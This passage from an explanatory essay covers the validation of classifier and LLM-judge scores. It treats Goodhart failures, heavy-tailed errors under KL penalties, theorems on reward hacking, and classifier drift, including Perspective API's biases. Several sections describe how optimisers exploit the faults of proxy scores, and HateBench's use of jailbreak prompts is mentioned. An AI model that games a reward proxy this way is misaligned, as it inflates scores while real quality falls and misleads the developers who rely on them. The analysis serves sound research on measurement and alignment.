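A good hope score would correlate with sentiment about as strongly as readers' hope ratings do, at 0.50. Length, by contrast, has almost no relation to readers' hope ratings. If length has nothing to do with hope, Cronbach and Meehl's calculation implies that at least 12% of the variance in the hope score (0.35 squared) is irrelevant to hope.

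Campbell and Fiske's full matrix also includes the reliability of each measure, which the publisher would need to know before rejecting the classifier. If readers rated hope far less consistently than sentiment, noise in their ratings could partly explain the low correlation of 0.45.

The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed in much the same way. Its subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.31 and 0.48 with matching subtests of a test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

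### Changing one thing at a time

Correlations can't show how the score would change if a story became more hopeful and nothing else changed. To test this, the publisher can use paired edits, scoring two versions of a story that differ in only one respect. Some edits should change only the concept (here, hopefulness), and others only a nuisance feature, which is something that shouldn't affect the score.

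One test could use a story about a widow who sells her late husband's fishing boat. In one version she keeps the fishing licence in a drawer for her daughter, and in the other she burns it because nobody in the family will fish again. The endings are equally long and gloomy, but only the first leaves a future open, so it should score higher. For a nuisance edit, the publisher keeps the licence in the drawer but replaces the rain with sunshine, or adds 200 words about the harbour. Neither change should affect the score much.

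If the publisher did this with 70 stories, it might find that keeping the future open adds 0.04 to the average score, while sunshine adds 0.15 and the extra description adds 0.06 (again, these figures are illustrative). Hope would affect the classifier's output, so the classifier would meet the causal condition taken literally, but sunshine would affect the output almost four times as much. A generator optimized for this score could therefore raise its score more by adding sunshine than by adding hope.

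A paired edit can change the concept unintentionally. For example, sunshine at the end of a story can symbolize hope. Readers should therefore rate both versions without knowing which is which, to confirm that the edit changed what it was supposed to change. If a language model makes the edits, it may also alter the style. The results hold only for stories like those the publisher edited, and they don't show whether the classifier stays accurate on new text.

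The idea has precedents in psychological testing. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more informative than a plain retest, and mentioned experiments in which people were told either to answer a test truthfully or to impress an employer. They also discussed coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the test is responding to something real, but if only the scores improve, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual ability. The publisher can likewise ask whether any training that raises its generator's hopefulness score also makes the text more hopeful.

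### When a longer rubric changes the verdict

The publisher can also keep the story the same and change the rest of the prompt. A score is invariant if changes irrelevant to the concept don't affect it. An LLM judge's answer to whether a story is hopeful should not, on the face of it, change because the rubric also covers grammar and pacing.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of invariance in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They took 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and shortened them to phrases like "Be warm" and "Do not lie". In 500 scenarios, six judge models decided whether an AI's reply broke each rule. The judges saw each rule both on its own and within the full list, where they had to give a verdict on every rule. The researchers repeated each call five times.

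Depending on the judge, between 64.9% and 78.9% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two conditions. Nearly all the changes were towards leniency when judges saw the whole list. In one scenario, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and that it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules. Many of the largest shifts were in style rules, including "Be warm", which is probably the closest of these rules to hopefulness.

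Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict on a list with the verdict implied by its separate answers, counting a reply as a violation if it broke any rule. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Chance errors could explain at least some of this increase, because they accumulate over a long list. If a judge wrongly flagged any given rule 1% of the time, at random, in both conditions, its two verdicts on replies that break no rules would conflict 4% of the time with two rules and 49% with 57, even though the list had no influence on it. But random error would not make judges consistently more lenient on the same rule, so the changes in individual rules are stronger evidence.

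The study doesn't establish which verdicts were right, because there is no answer key. A judge may be too strict when given a rule alone, or too lenient when given the list. Reading rules together can also be legitimate. The researchers point out that lawyers interpret a provision in light of the text around it, but they object that judge models do this without anyone having decided how the rules should interact.

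The publisher's test results may not hold if the rubric changes. It might check the hopefulness question on its own against 500 labelled stories, measure the true-positive and false-positive rates, and then add the question to a rubric with 30 criteria. If this makes the judge more or less lenient, the measured rates no longer apply, and a correction based on them will give the wrong share of hopeful stories. A comparison between two generators could still be correct if the shift affects both equally. Liao and colleagues studied rule violations, not ratings of fiction, so the size of any shift for hopefulness is unknown. The publisher can measure it cheaply by scoring the same stories with the question alone and with the full rubric.

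The researchers' remedies worked only in part. Making judges go through the list rule by rule reduced the conflicts for three models and increased them for two. Further training cut the conflict rate for one judge, Gemma-4-31B, from 70.9% to 37.5%. But the training rewarded overall verdicts that matched the model's own separate verdicts, and the researchers consider it equally valid to train the separate verdicts to match the overall one. Greater consistency therefore doesn't show that the judge has become more accurate.

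### How much validation is enough

The main objection to demanding this proof is that the work costs too much and never ends, so a developer could reasonably ask why anyone should start it. The publisher wanted a classifier because it couldn't afford enough readers, and the measurement theorists are asking for several new studies that need readers. They also don't promise a final answer. Messick called validation a continuing process, and Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'"

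The usual reply is that the evidence needed depends on how the score is used. The 1999 edition of the American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Suzanne Lane quotes in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, defined validity in terms of the proposed uses of a test. Messick held that no single form of evidence is compulsory if a compelling argument supports the use without it. Following the measurement theorist Kane, he suggested listing the assumptions behind a particular use and focusing on the doubtful ones.

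If the publisher only wants an alarm for sudden drops in its monthly average, it mainly needs a stable score and an occasional look at the stories behind a change. Even a score that mostly measures sentiment might work, as long as hope and sentiment tend to fall together. To compare two generators, the publisher should find out how their stories differ in length, mood and vocabulary, then test whether those features affect the score. If one generator writes longer stories and padding raises the score, the comparison is unreliable. Most of the tests in this section are unnecessary for either purpose.

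Some of the most informative evidence takes fairly little work to collect. If the effect of an edit varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 70 pairs give the publisher an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. The fishing-boat experiment needs four versions of each story, so readers would check 280 texts. Separating two similar generators by human ratings alone takes thousands.

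This reply gives developers much discretion, and they may overlook the assumption that matters most. Messick acknowledged that an argument for a test can be incomplete or misdirected, and gave an example from Kane's own work. Kane had examined seven assumptions behind a test that assigned students to remedial algebra or calculus. None covered the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. A hopefulness score could have the same flaw if a cheerful opening can make up for a hopeless ending.

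The publisher needs the strongest proof when it uses the score as a fitness score, because it then has to assume that only hope will push a story to the top of the scale. Paired edits can test whether weather, length or any other feature someone thinks of beforehand also affects the score, but an optimiser may find a feature that nobody thought to test.

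## The case that optimisation makes any fixed score unreliable

Critics of optimisation argue that correlations and paired edits test the score on the wrong stories. These tests show how the score behaves on stories like the ones the publisher tested. But if the publisher generates 1,000 stories for a prompt and keeps the highest scorer, the score has to be accurate for roughly the top-scoring thousandth of what the generator writes. A random validation sample of 300 stories contains, on average, 0.3 of those.

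Selection also changes the errors. If a story's score is its true hopefulness plus an error, the error may average zero across all stories but will average above zero among the winners, because a positive error helps a story reach the top. The harder the search, the more the outcome depends on the largest errors, which a validation study is least likely to include. This applies to any fixed score, meaning one from a classifier that nobody retrains or replaces while the optimiser runs.

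### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure. If the classifier makes random errors, the story with the highest score is probably hopeful, but errors probably also raised its score, so it will usually be less hopeful than its score suggests.

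Extremal failure happens when selecting for high scores picks stories unlike those on which the score was accurate. In ordinary fiction, a character who occasionally mentions tomorrow may well be hopeful, and the classifier may have learned that more mentions mean more hope. A story that mentions tomorrow in every sentence would then score very high but be unreadable. The rule may fail because it was a simplification that worked only for ordinary stories, or because the relationship between mentions and hope changes beyond some point.

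Causal failure requires changing the stories, whereas noise and extremes can do damage through selection alone. Suppose writers often end hopeful stories at dawn, and the score rewards that ending. Choosing existing stories that end at dawn would favour hopeful ones, but rewriting a bleak story to end at dawn would raise its score without making it more hopeful. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation produces longer answers that are no better.

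Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. If the publisher pays freelance writers for every story that scores above 0.8, the writers have a reason to find out what raises the score, such as an ending set at dawn, and write that. A generator that merely drifts towards high scores is not an adversary in this sense. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were.

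### Why noise alone never makes quality fall

Let Q be a story's true hopefulness, Z an independent error and S = Q + Z the score, and let Q and Z both follow normal distributions. Since Z is independent of Q, the covariance of Q and S is just Var(Q), and the variance of S is Var(Q) + Var(Z). For normal variables like these, the expected value of Q for a given score lies on a straight line, and the slope of that line is the covariance divided by the variance of S:

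E[Q | S = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[S]) · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues state this result and show that it also holds approximately when the errors are not normally distributed but stay within a narrow range.

Suppose, for illustration, that the generator's stories average 50 points on an open-ended hopefulness scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the error averages zero, also with a standard deviation of 10. The slope is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, so a story that scores 70 has an expected hopefulness of 60, and half of its apparent gain is due to error. If the error is twice as large, the slope drops to 0.2 and the same story has an expected hopefulness of 54, which is still above average. The slope can't be negative because variances can't be. Noise of this kind therefore shrinks the gain from selection, but a higher score always means higher expected hopefulness.

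The result survives some dependence between error and quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two have a covariance c, which changes the slope to

(Var(Q) + c) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z) + 2c)

This is negative only if c is below −Var(Q). In that case the score also correlates negatively with hopefulness across ordinary stories, and the publisher would probably discover this in its first validation study. If all the variables are normally distributed, a correlation measured before optimisation is therefore enough to determine whether selecting for higher scores helps, so the critics' argument requires errors that are not normally distributed.

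A weak correlation among the top scorers is not enough to show that optimisation has made a score unreliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation within the top fraction shrinks towards zero even in the normally distributed case, where harder selection keeps improving quality.

### How a rare fault takes over

Suppose that one story in 1,000 contains something, perhaps a greeting-card verse, that makes the classifier add 100 points regardless of how hopeful the story is. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this fault. It lowers the correlation between score and hopefulness only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a random sample of 300 stories has a 74% chance of containing no such story. The table gives the average hopefulness of the story the publisher keeps, using the same illustrative figures as before.

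| Stories per prompt | Error-free score | Normal error | Normal error plus rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 67.7 | 66.1 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 72.9 | 59.7 |

With up to 100 stories per prompt, the fault makes little difference. With 1,000, at least one story has the fault 63% of the time, and a faulty story then almost always wins. From 100 to 1,000 stories, the winning score keeps rising, but hopefulness drops by more than six points. The error is still independent of hopefulness, and only the shape of its distribution has changed.

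### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The fault in the table has a fixed size, but some errors can be arbitrarily large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for power laws. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what such errors do under two models of optimisation. In the simpler one, the optimiser keeps only texts that score above a threshold, which then rises without limit. Their theorem has four conditions:

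- The error is independent of quality.
- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed.
- High quality is sufficiently rarer than large error: for some p above 1, the ratio of their tail probabilities at t shrinks faster than 1/tᵖ.

Under these conditions, the expected quality of the surviving texts returns to the average of unselected text. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although optimisation only fails to raise expected quality and does not lower it below that average. If instead the error is independent of quality and its tail is lighter than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

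Selecting more strictly on a score can erase the gains in quality even when the two are almost perfectly correlated at first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score's error follows a power law, with a standard deviation 1/256 that of quality. The initial correlation is above 0.9999. As selection tightens, expected quality rises, then drops sharply and eventually returns to its starting value.

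The second model is reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the original generator. Developers use this penalty partly to keep the generator producing texts that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this. Suppose the scores of the original generator's texts are heavy-tailed with a finite average, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Then for any target score and any divergence limit above zero, some generator exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such generators approaches a value no higher than the original's. This theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of quality.

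The proof alters the original generator in one respect, by raising the share of texts that score above some huge threshold t to c/t. Those texts contribute more than c to the average score, and the divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / original probability of exceeding t]

Suppose the original probability is 1/t³ and c is 10. When t is 1,000, the altered generator writes one such text in 100, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. When t is 1,000,000, it writes one in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. In both cases the average score rises by more than 10 points, but readers would find almost every story unchanged. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the same alteration would require a divergence of about 10 nats at both thresholds, as much as picking the best of 60,000 texts.

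The theorem shows that these generators exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which may let quality grow as well. They also found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

A bounded score rules out the KL result, because a hopefulness score between 0 and 1 cannot average more than 1. The log odds that Ziegler and colleagues used as a reward have no such bound. But converting log odds to a 0–1 score would not change which story best-of-n selects, because the stories stay in the same order. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. It proves that the score then cannot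 grow without limit at a fixed divergence, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws. This limits how much the score can be inflated but doesn't guarantee better texts.

### When the error depends on the text

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error varies with the story. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed and the score is perfectly accurate except on middling texts, those within one standard deviation of the average. For those texts, the error is normal and averages zero, but varies twice as much as quality does. The most extreme scores then come from middling texts, because only they have large enough errors. As selection gets stricter, expected quality approaches the upper edge of the middling band, not the average as Kwa and colleagues state, so no amount of further selection will deliver an outstanding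 story.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which quality falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. The publisher could measure bias and variance separately for bleak, middling and hopeful stories and find nothing wrong. The error distributions differ only in their tails, which are heaviest for the worst texts, so the highest scores go to terrible stories with extremely large errors in their favour.

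These examples assume that the error follows a stable distribution. Reinforcement learning can push a generator towards texts that the original generator would practically never write. No sample of practical size from the original generator covers them, and the classifier may have learned nothing about them in training. Gao and colleagues consider this extremal failure the main reason true quality fell in their experiments, because their noise formula alone predicts that quality would rise steadily.

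Distance from the original generator is an imperfect guide to how unreliable a score has become. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a classifier may already be badly wrong about texts close to what the generator normally writes, and that an optimiser may move far from those texts in a direction where the classifier stays accurate. Best-of-n can only return stories that the original generator wrote, yet in the table it still selects the greeting-card verse.

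### Nearly every score is hackable in principle

Perhaps the publisher could rule out such failures in advance by building a good enough score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible in reinforcement learning. A policy in this field is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a story generator is a policy that gives the probability of each next word. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

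J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under each function. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. This means that when one is the true reward and the other is a proxy for it, raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

This standard is very demanding, because even a classifier that ranks every story correctly can fail it. Suppose three stories have a true hopefulness of 10, 6 and 0, and the classifier scores them 10, 4 and 0. One generator always writes the middle story, so it averages 6 for hopefulness and 4 for score. Another writes either the best story or the worst with equal probability, so it averages 5 for both. Moving from the first generator to the second raises the average score from 4 to 5 but lowers average hopefulness from 6 to 5.

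Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises the problem. If the set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A set is open, roughly, if any small change to the probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, and it still applies when the set is limited to policies that come close to the best proxy reward. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and unless the two directions agree, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

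Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies is finite, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem: the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic would then earn more reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

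The theorem's implications for real generators are less clear. A neural network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible passages of text, so the set of generators that training can produce need not contain an open set. A publisher that only chooses how many stories to sample, from 1 to 1,000, has a finite set of options. The theory guarantees that some unhackable score exists for a finite set, but not that the publisher's classifier provides one.

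The theorem also gives neither the probability of hacking nor the size of the loss. One reversed pair of policies makes a score hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no optimiser would move from one policy to the other. The definition also counts complicated behaviour that has a low score and a high true value, which is harmless because an optimiser is unlikely to discover it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

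The publisher mostly cares about one pair of policies, the generator before and after optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable on such a pair, an optimised policy and a reference policy. A score can be unhackable on that pair and still be hackable on the set of all policies.

### What limited optimisation can still achieve

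Defenders of classifier scores can reply that the fair comparison is with no optimisation at all. In the table, even the faulty classifier adds 16 points of hopefulness when the publisher chooses among 100 stories. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a related complaint that the theory often measures performance against the best possible outcome, so it can't separate a disappointing result from a harmful one. They propose using the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent as the baseline. The publisher's baseline is a single unselected story, worth 50 points. Choosing among 1,000 stories with the faulty classifier is wasteful, but the result is still above the baseline, at 59.7 points.

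Some errors in a score matter more than others. Wahi notes that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks texts perfectly, so selecting by it does no harm. Wahi also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that selection by an imperfect score can produce steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. Some errors only slow reinforcement learning. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall around a poor text that the original generator often writes, if that text's score is above the generator's average but below the best text's.

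*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of both positions for agents acting in an environment. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. But if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxy improves on the starting point, however little information about the true reward is available. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that developers who optimise rewards must restrict the available policies or limit optimisation to prevent reward hacking.

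How tight the limit has to be depends on errors that validation rarely measures. Suppose the publisher's score correlates 0.9 with true hopefulness. If quality and error are normally distributed, the publisher can select as strictly as it likes. If the error follows a power law and quality is bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule is that selecting more narrowly than about the top half, roughly the selectivity of best-of-two, may already be counterproductive. The publisher can't tell from theory which case applies. Experiments are needed to find how much a particular generator and optimiser can optimise against a particular classifier before real quality stops rising, and how far quality falls after that.

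## Whether a tested classifier stays accurate on new text

A classifier can become less accurate before anyone optimises against it, because its test results apply only to one version of the classifier and one collection of texts. If the publisher tests its hopefulness classifier on last year's stories, the results may not hold for stories that are longer, in another dialect or from a new generator. The vendor may also update the classifier without telling anyone. The resulting errors can look like gaming, so the publisher needs to know how many would occur without any gaming.

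### False alarms after detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, took a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and tried three ways of making it less toxic:

- They removed web pages that Perspective API scored as toxic from the training data. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages.
- They filtered the model's output, generating up to four continuations of a prompt and returning the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, they returned the lowest scorer.
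- They steered the model as it wrote, using the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*.

Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned on public comments, so that they would not select texts with Perspective, which they used for evaluation. The separation was incomplete because they used Perspective to filter the training data.

Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter reduced the automatically measured probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On toxic prompts, it fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

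The researchers then had 49 annotators rate 300 continuations per setting, with at least three people rating each text. High Perspective scores had become rare, so the researchers included more high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to compensate. On average, human and Perspective scores rose and fell together, and readers also judged the model less toxic under the methods that did well on Perspective.

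Among the texts that still scored above 0.75, however, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the researchers used stronger detoxification methods or combined them. After strong detoxification, most of these texts were false positives. The evidence is weakest for the combination of all three methods, where only three of the rated texts reached the top score band. Annotators also agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement.

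### Why a better generator produces worse flags

Much of this would happen with a classifier whose error rates never changed. The share of flagged texts that really have the property is called precision, and it depends on the base rate p as well as on the true-positive and false-positive rates:

precision = tpr·p / (tpr·p + fpr·(1 − p))

The denominator is the observed rate that classify-and-count reports, and the numerator is the part of it that is correct.

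Suppose the publisher uses low hopefulness scores to flag bleak stories, which an editor then reads. The classifier catches 80% of bleak stories and wrongly flags 2% of the others. For 10,000 stories, the illustrative results are:

| Share of stories that are bleak | Bleak stories flagged | Other stories flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 2% | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 199 | 17% |

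The editor used to find that four in five flagged stories were bleak, but now finds that only one in six is. The generator has improved and writes fewer bleak stories, so most of the remaining flags are the classifier's mistakes. The proportion fell even though no process has learned to exploit the classifier.

This accounts for the main pattern in the detoxification experiment. Stronger measures left fewer toxic texts, so a larger share of the high scores were errors. It also explains how the averages could still agree. In the table, the number of flags correctly falls as the generator improves, but only fourfold, from 980 to 239, while the true number of bleak stories falls twentyfold.

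The calculation assumes fixed error rates, but filtering probably changes them. An output filter removes the most obviously toxic texts, so the toxic texts that remain are likely to be subtler and harder for a second classifier to catch. If the true-positive rate in the example dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, precision at a base rate of 0.5% would be 9% instead of 17%.

A low base rate also means that a developer can lower the score more by reducing false alarms than by removing bleak stories. When 0.5% of stories are bleak, the classifier flags 2.4% of all stories. Removing every remaining bleak story would reduce that to 2.0%, but halving the false alarms, perhaps by avoiding some harmless subject that the classifier wrongly flags, would reduce it to 1.4%. Similarly, Welbl and colleagues could not tell from their own results whether even lower scores would mean less toxicity or only more side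 effects.

### Which harmless texts get flagged

Base rates determine how many flags are false, but not which harmless texts are flagged. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring texts from a model with both the strictest training filter and the output filter. Five of them contain "spiciness", "spiciest", "spiccato" or "spiculatus", which all begin with the letters of an ethnic slur. One, a description of a beer, scored 0.90. The shared letters are the most likely explanation for these scores, and a classifier with this fault would have it at any base rate.

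The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the model's high-scoring continuations. Part of this increase may be due to a drop in truly toxic texts, which would make a constant number of false alarms a larger share of flagged texts. This could explain the whole increase only if the number of flagged texts fell to about a seventh of the original. The published toxicity metrics count prompts instead of texts, so they don't show whether this happened.

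Base rates can't explain why the word was already six times as common among flagged texts before any detoxification. Perspective seems to have scored harmless uses of it as toxic, and the model also seems to have used it often in abuse. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. Early evaluations by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, give clearer evidence of bias. They found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

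Perspective gave 27.9% of tweets in African-American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in what the dataset calls White-aligned English. This gap alone doesn't show bias against a dialect, because it could also reflect a real difference between the tweets. Welbl and colleagues therefore used the tweets as prompts and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

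| Model and prompt dialect | Probability of toxicity, Perspective | Average toxicity, human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Original, African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Original, White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Filtered training data, African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Filtered training data, White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The researchers concluded that people found similar toxicity in both dialects, while Perspective's scores differed between them. But Perspective's column gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, while the human column gives an average over single continuations. If all prompts were equally risky, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to about 5% and 3.5% of single continuations, and 100 ratings are too few to detect a gap that small. The comparison is consistent with dialect bias but doesn't establish it.

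### One classifier as both filter and judge

Perspective's errors are especially hard to notice when developers use it both to train a model and to evaluate it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Other researchers used its scores as training labels, then graded the resulting models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled.

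Suppose the filter wrongly removes harmless text in some dialect. The model then learns to write less of that dialect, so Perspective flags less of its output and the toxicity score improves. Abuse that Perspective fails to recognise stays in the training data, and similar abuse in the model's output goes undetected. Because Perspective is used both to filter the training data and to score the output, the score reveals neither mistake.

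Welbl and colleagues could see the first effect because they also measured how well their models predicted various kinds of text. Filtering the training data made the models worse at predicting all of them, but more so for African-American English than for White-aligned English, and for sentences about actresses than for those about male actors. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool should be independent of what it evaluates. A second classifier only partly meets that requirement if it learned from similar comments with similar labels.

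### Rare failures in a deployed product

Low base rates are a practical problem for companies that use LLM judges to look for rare failures. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, runs judges over the tools' output, each checking for one kind of failure, such as false claims or excessive praise. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026), a second judge re-examined all of the roughly 140,000 failures flagged in six months of evaluations and confirmed about 6% of them. A lenient second judge could produce the same figure, so the team also examined flags on a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases.

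The 21 judges had raised 4,002 flags on these cases, of which only 24 were correct (0.6% precision). The team then required most judges to return a fail verdict on several repeated runs before a flag counted, chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure, and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures counted. The new versions raised 88 flags on the same cases, of which 43 were correct (49% precision).

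Both rounds used the same cases, so the improvement did not come from a higher base rate. The judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in each round, and the share that were false alarms fell from 7.6% to 0.09%. If the 43 confirmed failures were the only real ones, a false-positive rate of 1% would have left precision at only about 8%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Rohlfs and colleagues audited the old flags with fixed rules and human assessment but checked all the new ones by hand. They also tuned the judges on the benchmark that produced the final figures, so precision on new text may be lower. The revised judges caught all 570 synthetic failures that the team had designed to be severe and obvious, but that test doesn't measure how many milder failures they now miss.

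### New generators, genres and languages

A classifier's error rates can change when a different model generates the text. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, often with jailbreak prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and labelled 7,838 of the texts by hand. The Perspective classifier's F1 score was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4.

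Part of that drop could come from the base rate, because 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful and only 31% of the GPT-4 texts were. But accuracy on the harmless texts alone, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also fell, from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to swearing, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's. The defence of classifier scores as a way to rank generators depends on the classifier wrongly flagging the same share of each generator's harmless texts, but Perspective wrongly flagged about 19% of GPT-3.5's and 54% of GPT-4's.

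An LLM judge's agreement with people can vary with the generator too. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, compared labels from an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, with human labels on 100 texts from each of nine generators. The judge's labels differed from the human labels on 36% of texts from OPT, an older model, but on only 1% of those from GPT-3.5. Some of the OPT texts may be hard to judge, since the annotators in the original study also agreed with one another least on text from that model.

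Accuracy also depends on the property being scored. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven LLM judges on 200 short Persian literary texts about hope, despair, longing, love and friendship, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Five annotators rated every text, and the researchers calculated how well each judge's ranking matched the annotators' ranking. The table gives the average correlation across the seven judges.

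| Property | Human-written texts | Model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.396 | 0.401 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.296 | 0.364 |
| Elaboration | 0.347 | 0.333 |
| Creativity | 0.339 | 0.196 |
| Emotion | 0.196 | 0.089 |
| Attractiveness | 0.073 | 0.073 |

The judges' scores for creativity and emotion correlated less well with human ratings on model-written text than on human-written text, but their scores for the other properties showed no such decline. With 100 texts of each kind, a difference of this size could be due to chance. The correlations would also be lower if the model's texts varied less in creativity and emotion, because people and judges would then have smaller differences to agree on. Still, a publisher that had tested an emotion judge only on human-written text would have little reason to expect the same agreement on its generator's stories.

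Classifier errors can vary widely with language, as Perspective's do. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) compared Perspective's scores for German text with its scores for other languages. On average, moderation based on those scores would affect four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translations of the same content. Because the meaning was the same, different base rates of toxicity are unlikely to explain the gap.

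Text length can affect a classifier's accuracy for technical reasons. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A hopefulness classifier with the same limit would score a 2,000-word story on roughly its first 90 words. Welbl and colleagues note that the standard test cuts every continuation after 20 tokens, which can shorten a harmless word to "ass" and cause a false alarm.

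### When the classifier changes

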